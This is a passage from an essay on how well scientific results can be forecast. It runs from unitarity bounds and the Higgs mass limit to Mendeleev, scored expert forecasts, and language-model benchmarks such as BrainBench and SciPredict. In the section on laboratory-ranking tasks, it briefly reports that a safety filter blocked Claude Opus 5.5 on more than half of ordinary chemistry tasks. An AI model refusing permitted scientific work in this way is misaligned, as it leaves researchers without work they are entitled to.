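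Particle physicists can often do better, because many of their theories are effective theories. An effective theory describes what happens up to some energy and leaves out whatever matters only above it. Physicists measure both energies and masses in GeV, or billions of electronvolts. One GeV is a little more than the energy of a proton at rest, and 1,000 GeV make one TeV.

Suppose an effective theory leaves out particles that matter only above an energy Λ. At a lower energy E, those particles cause corrections that shrink as a power of E/Λ. If Λ is 10,000 GeV and E is 100 GeV, a correction proportional to the square of the ratio changes the result by about one part in 10,000. Physicists can therefore use the theory without knowing what happens above Λ, but for the same reason they learn little from low-energy experiments about the theory that will replace it.

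Some effective theories show where they must fail. The probabilities of all outcomes of a collision must add up to 1, a condition that physicists call unitarity. If a calculated probability keeps growing with energy, it will eventually exceed 1, and the calculation must go wrong at or before that energy. Physicists still use this test. For example, *Searching for the neutral triple gauge couplings* (2025) applies it to possible corrections to the present theory at a muon collider.

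### Where Fermi's theory breaks down

In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of the weak force, which causes some atomic nuclei to decay. In his theory a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, and all four particles meet at a single point. The constant G_F gives the strength of the force, and its modern value is 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻².

Quigg (2015), in *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective*, applies the unitarity test to a collision in which a neutrino and an electron turn into a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and another neutrino:

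1. Physicists divide a collision into parts according to its angular momentum, J. Each part has an amplitude a_J, from which they calculate probabilities. Unitarity requires that a_J be no larger than 1 in size.
2. Because the particles meet at a point, only the part with J = 0 contributes here. Its amplitude is proportional to G_F. An amplitude is a pure number, while G_F has the units of one over energy squared, so the formula must also contain the square of the collision energy E. The full calculation gives a₀ = G_F E²/(π√2).
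3. At 1 GeV, a₀ is less than three millionths. It reaches 1 at E = (π√2/G_F)^(1/2), or about 617 GeV.

The figure depends on the collision and on the criterion for failure. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) gets 870 GeV for a similar process, and Wulzer's *Behind the Standard Model* (2019) uses a looser criterion and gets about 3 TeV. The limit is therefore uncertain by a factor of about five, but every version of the calculation gives a limit.

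No experiment had come close to the limit. According to *The Electroweak Theory*, reaching it with electrons at rest would take a neutrino beam of about 370 million GeV, over 50,000 times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists knew the theory would fail even though it agreed with their low-energy measurements. T. D. Lee wrote in *Physics Today* in 1972 that there were "irrefutable reasons to expect major changes" in it.

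The calculation left open whether something new would stop the amplitude from growing or the weak force would become so strong that physicists could no longer calculate its effects by adding up ever smaller corrections. Fermi's theory could not describe either case, so both required a new theory.

The first possibility turned out to be correct. The particles do not meet at a point but exchange a heavy particle, the W boson. In the formulas, this replaces G_F by

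G_F × M_W²/(M_W² + q²),

where M_W is the W's mass and q the momentum that it carries across. When q is much smaller than M_W, the fraction is almost 1 and Fermi's theory returns. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) therefore still uses Fermi's theory for the decay of the muon. The muon's mass is 0.106 GeV and the W's about 80 GeV, so the error is only of the order of two parts in a million.

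By the time experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W in 1983, physicists had a fairly precise estimate of its mass. Wulzer points out that this estimate came from a specific new theory and measurements of neutrinos, not from the breakdown of Fermi's theory. If the new theory had been wrong, the estimate would have been worthless, but experimenters who kept raising the energy would still have found something.

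The search for the top quark also shows the difference between a limit and a guess. After physicists found the bottom quark, a similar calculation showed that something new had to appear below about 3 TeV. Most of them expected the top quark to be much lighter than it is, and searches at several colliders failed to find it. Physicists kept looking because the limit still held, and in 1995 experimenters near Chicago found the top quark at about 173 GeV.

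### The 1977 bound on the Higgs boson

The W boson cured the problem in Fermi's theory but brought a similar one with it. If two W bosons collide while polarised along their direction of motion, the amplitude grows with the square of the energy. In the theory that Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam had proposed in the 1960s, another particle, the Higgs boson, cancels this growth. Lee, Quigg and Thacker (1977), in *The Strength of Weak Interactions at Very High Energies*, calculated what remains after the cancellation:

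1. At energies far above the Higgs mass M_H, the amplitude for the whole collision approaches −2√2 G_F M_H². It no longer grows with energy, but it is larger for a heavier Higgs.
2. Dividing by 16π gives the part with J = 0, whose size is G_F M_H²/(4π√2).
3. Unitarity requires this to be at most 1, so M_H² can be at most 4π√2/G_F. That makes M_H at most 1.23 TeV.
4. Pairs of W bosons can also turn into pairs of Higgs bosons or of Z bosons (the W's neutral relatives). In the mixture of these pairs that interacts most strongly, the amplitude is 3/2 times as large, so the limit on M_H² falls to two thirds of its previous value.

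The result is

M_H ≤ (8π√2/3G_F)^(1/2) ≈ 1 TeV.

Lee and colleagues left open the possibility of a heavier Higgs. They argued that if it was heavier, the W bosons would interact strongly at around 1 TeV, and experimenters would see them form short-lived combinations and appear in large numbers. *Physics for the future colliders* puts the limit at a collision energy of about 1.2 TeV for the case with no Higgs. So the forecast was that experimenters would find either a Higgs boson below about 1 TeV or strongly interacting W bosons near that energy.

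This was a large advance on what physicists had known. *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977), the longer paper by the same authors, described the Higgs mass as the only parameter of the theory that experiments had not constrained at all. A theoretical argument suggested that it was above about 4 GeV, and their calculation supplied the upper end of the range.

According to Wulzer, physicists relied heavily on the bound to justify building the LHC, which could reach the necessary energies. *No Higgs at the LHC* (2008), however, remarks that such theorems have a bad record in physics, and looks for ways the collider might find nothing. *From the LHC to Future Colliders* (2009) considers a Higgs that interacts too weakly, or decays too oddly, for experimenters to notice. These doubts were reasonable, because proving that something exists below 1 TeV doesn't prove that a detector will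 see it. But in 2012 two teams at the LHC, ATLAS and CMS, announced a particle of about 125 GeV, and their measurements since then agree with the simplest version of the Higgs boson.

The bound is a forecast at level 3, the constraints that an answer must meet. It also supports a forecast at level 4, about entities, that there would be either a Higgs boson or strongly interacting W bosons. It doesn't reach level 5, because Weinberg and Salam had already supplied the full theory. It also doesn't give a date. Discovering the Higgs boson took 35 years, partly because the US Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993.

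The bound applied even to theories that nobody had thought of. Whatever stopped the amplitude from growing had to appear near 1 TeV. However, the argument assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity still hold at that energy. A revolution that replaced the rules for calculating probabilities would have removed the guarantee, and the calculation does not show how likely that was.

### Naturalness and the missing particles

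Many physicists also expected the LHC to find supersymmetric particles, and it has not found any. Their main argument started from the size of the Higgs mass. If a deeper theory explains that mass, its square is the sum of two contributions, one from known particles at energies up to Λ, where new physics begins, and one from whatever lies above. The first contribution grows with Λ². Wulzer (2015), in *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs*, estimates its ratio to the observed value as

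Δ ≈ (Λ/450 GeV)².

If new physics begins at 1 TeV, Δ is about 5. If it begins at 10 TeV, Δ is about 490, so two unrelated numbers, each hundreds of times larger than the result, would have to cancel almost exactly. If no new physics appears below 10¹⁹ GeV, the two numbers must agree to 32 digits. Physicists call a theory natural if it needs no such coincidence, and many concluded that new physics must begin near 1 TeV.

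Supersymmetry would explain the cancellation. In a supersymmetric theory every known particle has a partner, and the partner's contribution to the Higgs mass has the opposite sign. The large terms then cancel automatically, provided the partners are not much heavier than about 1 TeV. Experimenters therefore had particular particles to look for.

In the simplest models, ATLAS and CMS have excluded supersymmetric partners of the gluon (the carrier of the strong force) with masses up to roughly 2.3 TeV, and of the top quark up to roughly 1.3 TeV. Some physicists had a bet on the outcome, first made in Copenhagen in 2000. Those who had backed supersymmetry conceded in 2016 and paid in cognac.

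The failure of the naturalness forecast gives little reason to doubt the Higgs bound, because the two arguments have different premises. A theory that breaks the unitarity limit predicts probabilities above 1, whereas an unnatural theory is consistent, since physicists can measure the Higgs mass and put the value into the equations. A forecast from naturalness requires assuming that a deeper theory explains the mass and that the separate contributions to that mass are unlikely to cancel. The second assumption is about how probable different values of the constants of nature are, and nobody has a sample of universes from which to estimate those probabilities.

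There was some evidence for relying on naturalness. In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the charm quark from a tiny difference in mass between two other particles, which would have required an accidental cancellation if the charm quark did not exist. Their figure of about 1.5 GeV was close to correct, and experimenters found particles containing the quark that autumn. But the same reasoning fails badly for the energy of empty space. Even if the calculation includes only energies up to 1 TeV, the natural value is more than 10⁵⁰ times too large. A forecaster in 2008 therefore had some reason to expect new particles, but not enough to be confident.

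Naturalness also set no firm upper limit on the masses of the new particles. Wulzer accepts that people may choose their own maximum for Δ. If we substitute a top-partner mass of 1.3 TeV for Λ, Δ is only about 8, which a supporter might tolerate, although detailed calculations for particular models often give higher values. Supporters can therefore keep the idea and move the particles to higher masses. The forecast in the Copenhagen bet could fail because the bettors had agreed on a deadline.

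### Why the next collider has no guarantee

The Higgs discovery removed the problem that had produced the earlier guarantees. The Standard Model, the present theory of the known particles and of all the forces except gravity, contains no amplitude that grows as a power of the energy. Some quantities still grow, but only logarithmically, and Wulzer reports that they stay within their limits up to the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV. He also finds no inconsistency in the possible decay of empty space into a state of lower energy. According to current measurements, this decay could happen, but it would probably take longer than the age of the universe.

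Gravity does set a limit on the present theory, which must fail by about 10¹⁹ GeV because gravitational amplitudes grow as the square of the ratio of the collision energy to the Planck energy. A collider reaching 100 TeV would still fall short of that limit by a factor of 10¹⁴. Physicists also know that the Standard Model leaves out dark matter and neutrino masses, but the particles responsible could be too heavy for any planned machine to produce, or interact too weakly for it to detect. Physicists can therefore be confident that a successor theory exists without knowing the energy at which they would first see signs of it.

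CERN is nevertheless planning a larger machine. In May, CERN (2026) announced that its Council had chosen the electron–positron version of the Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee) as its preferred successor to the LHC, which is due to run until 2041. The Council intends to decide by 2028 whether to build the FCC-ee. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) put the cost at about 16 billion euros and predicted difficult funding negotiations.

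FCC-ee would collide particles at lower energies than the LHC does but would measure the Higgs boson much more precisely. CERN claims "outstanding discovery potential" for it, a more modest claim than physicists could make for the LHC. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, considers the scientific case clear but the funding far from certain.

The critics' main complaint is that nothing guarantees the LHC's planned successor will discover anything new. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* reports Hossenfelder's 2020 argument that there is no reason why dark matter particles, if dark matter consists of particles at all, should appear in the new collider's energy range. NewsNowGr's *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)*, a Greek news report from May 2026, cites critics who note that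 the LHC has made no major discovery besides the Higgs and worry that the project would use up the field's money for decades. A planned second stage would collide protons at 100 TeV in the same tunnel, using technology that does not exist yet.

The philosopher Michela Massimi defends the collider by arguing that physics also progresses by excluding possibilities. Wulzer had similarly called the search for naturalness at the LHC a game that physicists could not lose, since finding nothing would also be informative. This is true, but much weaker than the claim behind the Higgs bound. Almost any careful experiment excludes something, so the argument doesn't show that this collider is a better use of 16 billion euros than several smaller experiments. The collider's supporters have a stronger argument, which is that it will almost certainly improve measurements of the Higgs if it works. That is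 a level 1 forecast, because it predicts that a problem will be solved but not what the answer will be.

Those measurements could also restore a guarantee. *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021) shows that if the Higgs boson interacts with other particles differently from what the Standard Model predicts, physicists can calculate an upper limit on the energy of the new physics responsible. A simplified version starts from the limit of 1.2 TeV for a world without a Higgs boson. Suppose the Higgs interacts with W bosons at κ times the predicted strength, with κ below 1. It then cancels only a fraction κ² of the growing amplitude, and the limit rises to

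1.2/√(1 − κ²) TeV.

If κ were 0.99, something new would have to appear below about 8.5 TeV, which the proton collider planned for the second stage should be able to reach. If κ were exactly 1, this calculation would give no upper limit, and supporters of the second stage would have to argue for it without one.

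## How well researchers and statistical models have predicted results

Lee, Quigg and Thacker calculated their bound on the Higgs boson from a theory that Weinberg and Salam had already written down. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had much less to work from in 1871, when he predicted several unknown elements. He had arranged the known elements by atomic weight so that those with similar chemistry fell into the same column. This left gaps, and according to Atomistry's *Eka-aluminium*, he had to assume that undiscovered elements belonged in them. He called the one below aluminium "eka-aluminium" and described it in detail.

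In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found a new metal in a zinc ore and named it gallium. It matched the forecast closely:

| Property | Eka-aluminium, as forecast in 1871 | Gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 |
| Density | 6.0 g/cm³ | 5.91 g/cm³ |
| Melting point | low | 29.8 °C |
| Atoms in the oxide | 2 of metal to 3 of oxygen | 2 of metal to 3 of oxygen |
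| Density of the oxide | 5.5 g/cm³ | 5.88 g/cm³ |

Lecoq de Boisbaudran had only a few milligrams to work with, and his first measurement of the density, about 4.7, didn't match Mendeleev's forecast. Mendeleev told him that he must have made a mistake. Slate's *Blogging the Periodic Table* points out that Mendeleev had hardly any evidence for saying so, but Lecoq de Boisbaudran soon published a corrected value close to the forecast.

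Mendeleev got his numbers by interpolating between neighbouring elements. For the gap below silicon, for example, the nearest known elements were silicon (atomic weight 28) above, tin (118) below, and zinc (65) and arsenic (75) on either side. Their atomic weights average 71.5. Mendeleev predicted 72, and germanium, discovered in 1886, has an atomic weight of 72.6.

Mendeleev didn't know why the elements fell into columns. Physicists explained this only in the 1920s, by the arrangement of electrons in atoms. So he successfully forecast at level 4 (entities and results) without the theory behind it. But his method worked only for elements that lay between known ones. His table had no gap for argon, which Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered in 1894, because nobody had yet isolated any element in its column. Mendeleev at first suspected that argon was a form of nitrogen. In 1904 he predicted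 two elements lighter than hydrogen, one of which he took to be the ether, but neither exists.

### Declarations that physics was nearly complete

A few physicists have tried to predict how much of their science was left to discover. Albert Michelson did so in *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, which he presented at the University of Chicago in July 1894. He warned that it is "never safe to affirm" that physics has no more marvels in store, but he thought it likely that "most of the grand underlying principles" were already settled. He expected later progress to come mainly from applying them rigorously, and quoted an unnamed eminent physicist as saying that the future truths of physics should be looked for in the sixth decimal place.

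In a 1903 book, Michelson used the remark about decimals to argue that precise measurement leads to discoveries, though people often repeat it as a sign of complacency. One of his examples was Rayleigh's finding that nitrogen taken from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen made from chemicals, a difference that led Rayleigh to argon.

Michelson's forecast about where discoveries would come from soon proved wrong. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because a screen near his apparatus glowed, and Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 from marks on a photographic plate. Neither discovery required measurements to six decimal places. His forecast about principles is harder to judge because he didn't list the ones he meant. Physicists still accept the conservation of energy but now treat Newton's laws of motion as an approximation.

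In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge on 29 April 1980, Stephen Hawking asked whether physicists might have "a complete, consistent and unified theory of the physical interactions" by 2000. His answer was "maybe", according to Johnston (2018) in *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics*. Near the end of the century, Hawking conceded in *The Theory of Everything* that "it doesn't look as if we are going to quite make it". In a 2002 lecture, *Godel and the End of Physics*, he suggested that a complete theory with a finite number of statements might be impossible.

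Because Hawking said "maybe," his forecast was too vague to be proved wrong. People have since retold it as a bolder claim, as they did with Kelvin's lecture. Horgan (2025), in *The End of Physics?*, remembers Hawking saying that physics was on the verge of such a theory.

### Lists of forecasts with scores

Nobody can estimate researchers' success rate from Michelson's and Hawking's statements, because people remember those statements mainly for having turned out badly. A fairer test would score every forecast on a list written in advance.

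Gordon and Helmer produced such a list at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. Experts with unusual answers give their reasons. The method is meant to help experts learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior.

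One of the six panels dealt with scientific breakthroughs. It gave a median date of 1980 for a reform of physical theory that would clear up the confusion between quantum theory and relativity and simplify particle physics. This forecast is at levels 1 and 2 (that a problem will be solved, and when). It is hard to score because physicists did simplify particle theory in the 1970s but still have no accepted quantum theory of gravity. The panel's forecast of controlled fusion power by the mid-1980s was wrong.

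In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman looked back at Gordon and Helmer's survey for RAND and picked out hits and misses, but didn't calculate a success rate. The experts had expected a world population of 8 billion in 2100, and it was already 7.8 billion when she wrote. One panellist predicted that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the other experts hadn't rejected the idea.

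The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a list that somebody did score. In 1967 they named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate them. As the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving describes the method, eight experts with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently gave each forecast one of five marks:

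1. a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. a good prediction that came true
3. a prediction that might still come true
4. wrong
5. so wrong that the rater wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking

A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. Fewer than half of the forecasts were accurate, although about 80 should have been if "very likely" meant a probability of 80 per cent.

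Under this rule, a forecast can count as a miss even if most raters thought it excellent. If five raters give it the best mark, 1, and three give it a 4, the average is 17/8, or about 2.1, which is a miss. A few borderline results may therefore depend on the method of averaging.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field. A likely reason is that computing became cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend. The scores suggest that forecasters should be more confident in fields with a long and regular trend. They can't be used to reliably compare science with technology, because nearly all of the forecasts were about inventions or practical uses of science.

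Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar success rate in earlier American forecasts. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped little, if at all, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. Forecasts of a technology's social effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

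### Predicting which concepts scientists will combine

Statistical models can make thousands of forecasts at once, which makes their success rates easier to measure. In *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks* (2019), the physicists Mario Krenn and Anton Zeilinger tried to predict which concepts in quantum physics researchers would combine within five years. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) describes a version for AI research, with a network ten times larger. The method has five steps:

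1. Software extracts a list of concepts from published papers.
2. Each concept becomes a point in a network. Two points get a link once both concepts have appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper.
3. The researchers take the network as it stood in a past year and calculate features of each unlinked pair, such as how many links each concept has and how many neighbours they share.
4. A model learns from earlier years which features tend to precede a new link.
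5. The model gives every unlinked pair a score, and the researchers check which pairs scientists actually went on to combine.

*A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022) describes the 2021 Science4Cast competition, in which entrants received the AI network up to 2017 and had to predict its new links by 2020. A common measure of success is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that later links than to a random pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best entries reached above 0.9.

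This is less useful than it sounds because few pairs ever link. Suppose one pair in a thousand links, and a model flags 80 per cent of those pairs and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 pairs, it flags 80 that link and 9,990 that don't, so less than 1 per cent of the flagged pairs link. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more of the real links.

Much of the models' success also comes from predicting links between popular concepts. Moutinho, Coutinho and Buffoni (2022), in *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts*, found that new links form mainly between concepts that already have many, and they made this the main feature of their model. Such a model can predict that researchers will combine two popular techniques, even though it has no information about whether the combination works. A correct forecast means only that both concepts appear in the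 same title or abstract, and the paper may report that they are unrelated.

A method called AUGUR tries to forecast topics that do not yet have names. Researchers from related fields begin to collaborate faster before a new topic emerges, a pattern that the computer scientist Angelo Salatino studied in *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019). AUGUR looks for clusters of existing topics where this is happening. Its makers checked whether a new topic descended from these clusters reached five publications within the next two years.

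*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reports that AUGUR's makers tested it on 1,408 topics that had appeared between 2000 and 2011. In the early years, up to 86 per cent of its clusters matched a new topic, and it found up to 76 per cent of the new topics. It did worse in later years. Its makers attributed this to topics not yet in their reference list, which is plausible but makes the later scores uncertain.

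AUGUR can predict where a new topic is likely to form, but not what its central idea will be. A physicist who noticed in 1895 that more of his colleagues were working on both heat and radiation might have expected something new to come of it, but he still wouldn't have had the idea that energy comes in steps.

### Telling real results from altered ones

Language models can make more specific forecasts, because they can read a description of an experiment. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues introduced an early test of this, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. Human experts and language models had to pick the original.

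The models did this by calculating how surprising each version was. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If every token had a probability of one half, for example, the perplexity would be 2. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

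The models were right 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for the 171 human experts and 50 per cent for guessing. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an item were right only 66.2 per cent of the time. Both models and experts were right more often when they were more confident, but different items were difficult for each. The rank correlation of item difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models.

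Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the answers. One sign of memorisation is that a model predicts a passage unusually well even though the passage is hard to compress. They found this sign for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts. The models also did no better on papers from January 2023 than on those from October, although the earlier papers had had more time to enter the training data.

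These checks don't rule out a subtler leak. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they may describe the background in a way that leads up to it. The altered versions changed only the result, so any such hints remained. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed. Luo and colleagues took this as evidence that the models combined the background and methods with the result, but the models may also have been picking up these hints.

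*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also do very well on BrainBench. They probably rely on statistical patterns that remain when the text is reversed. Forecasts based on such patterns can still be useful, but a high score isn't good evidence that a model predicts results by reasoning about the experiment.

### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could retrieve related papers. The researchers trained a system for the task and also tested it on unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in its training data.

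*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, without limiting them to a choice between two answers. The researchers used papers published after 31 March 2025 and turned off web search so that the models could not remember the answers or look them up. Forty per cent of the questions were multiple choice. For the rest, the models had to describe the result in words or give a number within an acceptable range.

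The models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts about 20 per cent. These scores are lower than those on BrainBench partly because guessing helps less. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which had three or four options, and got every other question wrong would score roughly 10 to 13 per cent, only slightly below the weakest models.

The experts' judgments of which results they could predict were much more reliable than the models'. When experts judged that nobody could answer a question without doing the experiment, they predicted the result correctly about 5 per cent of the time. When they judged prediction very feasible, they were correct about 80 per cent of the time. The models got about 20 per cent right in either case. For a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip, knowing which predictions to trust matters more than a few points of average accuracy.

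Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested AI models on 4,760 scientific advances made between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances after its knowledge cutoff (the date after which no text entered its training data), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the successful approach from four options 79.2 per cent of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right only 49.1 per cent of the time, less than the 57 per cent it would have scored by always answering "no". The dates it predicted were on average 9.5 months too late.

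On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 was also right only about half the time about advances from before its cutoff, even though the answers could have been in its training data. So its low score on later advances may reflect both difficulty with forecasting and how hard it is to tell a real finding from a slightly altered one.

In November, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, published a test for AI agents, which can search the web, write code and run simulations for up to eight hours. Each of the 116 tasks describes a set of laboratory experiments, such as the same reaction with 13 different additives, and asks the agent to rank them by outcome. The score is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties it equals

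1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of experiments and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. With four experiments, swapping the top two gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, but a safety filter blocked it on more than half of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431 at medium effort. At maximum effort it typically took almost five times as long and did no better. Tu and colleagues picked many of the public tasks partly by how well GPT-6 Astra did on them in trial runs, so these averages are weak evidence of how predictable laboratory results are in general.

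The other 16 tasks are better evidence, because they come from unpublished experiments and weren't chosen using model scores. Twelve of the 13 agent set-ups did better than random, but their success depended heavily on what the experimenters had measured. Every agent ranked ten battery electrolytes almost perfectly by conductivity, scoring at least 0.89, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they could withstand. Tu and colleagues compared the agents with random rankings, which doesn't show how well a chemist would have done.

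The agents' rankings agreed more with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents often predicted that an outcome would rise or fall steadily as one condition changed. In a task about a strain sensor at four temperatures, ten of the 13 agents ranked its response in order of temperature, but the measured response was almost unrelated to temperature. Averaging several agents' forecasts would not correct an error that most of them share.

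### Has any method predicted a new concept?

None of these methods has clearly predicted the content of a future theory. A concept network can predict links between the points it already contains, but it can't add a point for a concept that nobody has used. The forecasts in the experimental tests are about outcomes described in terms the researchers already have, so they are level 4 forecasts at most. Both kinds of forecast are useful, and they cover most of what scientists do during normal science.

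Yes-or-no questions also could not show that a model had predicted a new concept. Wu and colleagues asked, for example, whether researchers would show that a drug favouring one step in an opioid receptor's signalling could strengthen pain relief in mice without certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", and gave November 2029 as its date for a result that appeared in December 2025. Even if it had correctly answered "yes", the model would not have come up with the idea itself, because the question described the mechanism. MacIntyre's point about the wheel applies here too, since if a discovery consists in a new concept, the examiner has to explain that concept in order to ask about it.

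Open questions avoid this problem, and models do worse on them. Wu and colleagues also had six models propose their own solutions to scientific problems. The models often proposed something that might work, but it was usually not what scientists later did. GPT-5.4 scored highest for matching the scientists' approach, with only 3.3 out of 10, while the models' average scores for feasibility were between 4.8 and 6.0.

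*SciPaths* (2026) made the task easier by giving models the final contribution and asking which earlier advances it would need. The best model scored 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the needed advances it found. Models had the most trouble with the central methods.

An open question is a fair test only if the model's training data didn't include the concept it is meant to produce. Researchers could ask about discoveries made after the model was trained, or train a model only on text from before a past date. They would then have to judge whether its answer describes the same concept, which can be difficult. If a model trained only on physics from before 1900 wrote that "atoms may prefer certain energies", the sentence could express Einstein's idea of 1907 or something much vaguer.

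## Tests with AI models that know only the past

Researchers can test whether a language model can reach a new concept by training it only on text from before a known discovery, giving it the problem that scientists faced, and comparing its answer with the later theory. If a model passed such tests, they could apply the same method to today's science. A defender of Popper would point out that the model would then be making discoveries rather than predicting them, but researchers would still have the new theory.

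Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test early in 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as a test for artificial general intelligence. An AI system gets everything people knew before 1911 and has to produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

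In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, in *Communications of the ACM*:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee chooses a past breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it, with nothing from later.
3. The testers give the system the unsolved problems of the time. They try to avoid hints that would occur only to someone who knows the answer.
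4. A team acts as the system's research assistant. It supplies the result of any experiment that scientists of the time had done or could have done.
5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

The third step is harder than it sounds. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation by 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory the system is supposed to find, so the question gives away part of the answer.

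### What physicists had in 1911

Physicists in 1911 already had many of the ingredients of general relativity. They had special relativity, which conflicts with Newton's theory because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. They also knew that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Experimenters had confirmed this to one part in a billion, according to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers had measured an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, though some blamed it on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

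They also had the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and concluded that no experiment in a small enough laboratory can distinguish gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used the principle to calculate that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds.

What they lacked was the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time. In Einstein's theory of 1911 a single number at each point, the speed of light there, described the gravitational field. The finished theory needs ten numbers at each point, which together fix all distances and times nearby. He also had no equations for how matter produces the curvature. In 1915 he arrived at

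R_ik − ½g_ik R = −κT_ik,

where the left side describes the curvature, T_ik describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant.

Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come close to these equations by 1913. They rejected a nearly correct version because they thought it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and Einstein took two more years to find the mistake. So the correspondence requirement can also mislead people who misapply it.

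An examiner could mark some of a model's answer by its numbers. General relativity predicts that an orbit turns by an extra

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

radians each time round, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a the planet's average distance (strictly, half the long axis of the orbit) and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is about 0.104 seconds of arc. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which gives 43. However, the German teacher Paul Gerber had published the same formula in 1898, based on a theory of gravity that physicists later rejected. A model trained on text from before 1911 could repeat his formula, or adjust one of its own until it gave 43. The bending of starlight is a better check. General relativity gives 1.75 seconds of arc, about twice Einstein's figure of 1911, and nobody measured it until 1919.

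### GPT-1900 and its clues

Michael Hla built GPT-1900 to try an experiment of this kind. He trained the model, which has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 22 billion tokens of text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes his project, Machina Mirabilis, as an attempt at Hassabis's test. But GPT-1900's cutoff is 1900, so its training text doesn't include special relativity either.

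Hla, who publishes his models under the name mhla, describes the training in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*:

1. The model learned to predict the next token in old texts.
2. It continued with texts about physics.
3. Hla fine-tuned it, which means he trained it further on examples of the kind of answer he wanted.
4. He gave it evidence that contradicts nineteenth-century physics and asked it to reason through why the old theories failed. The training made answers that earned high rewards more likely.

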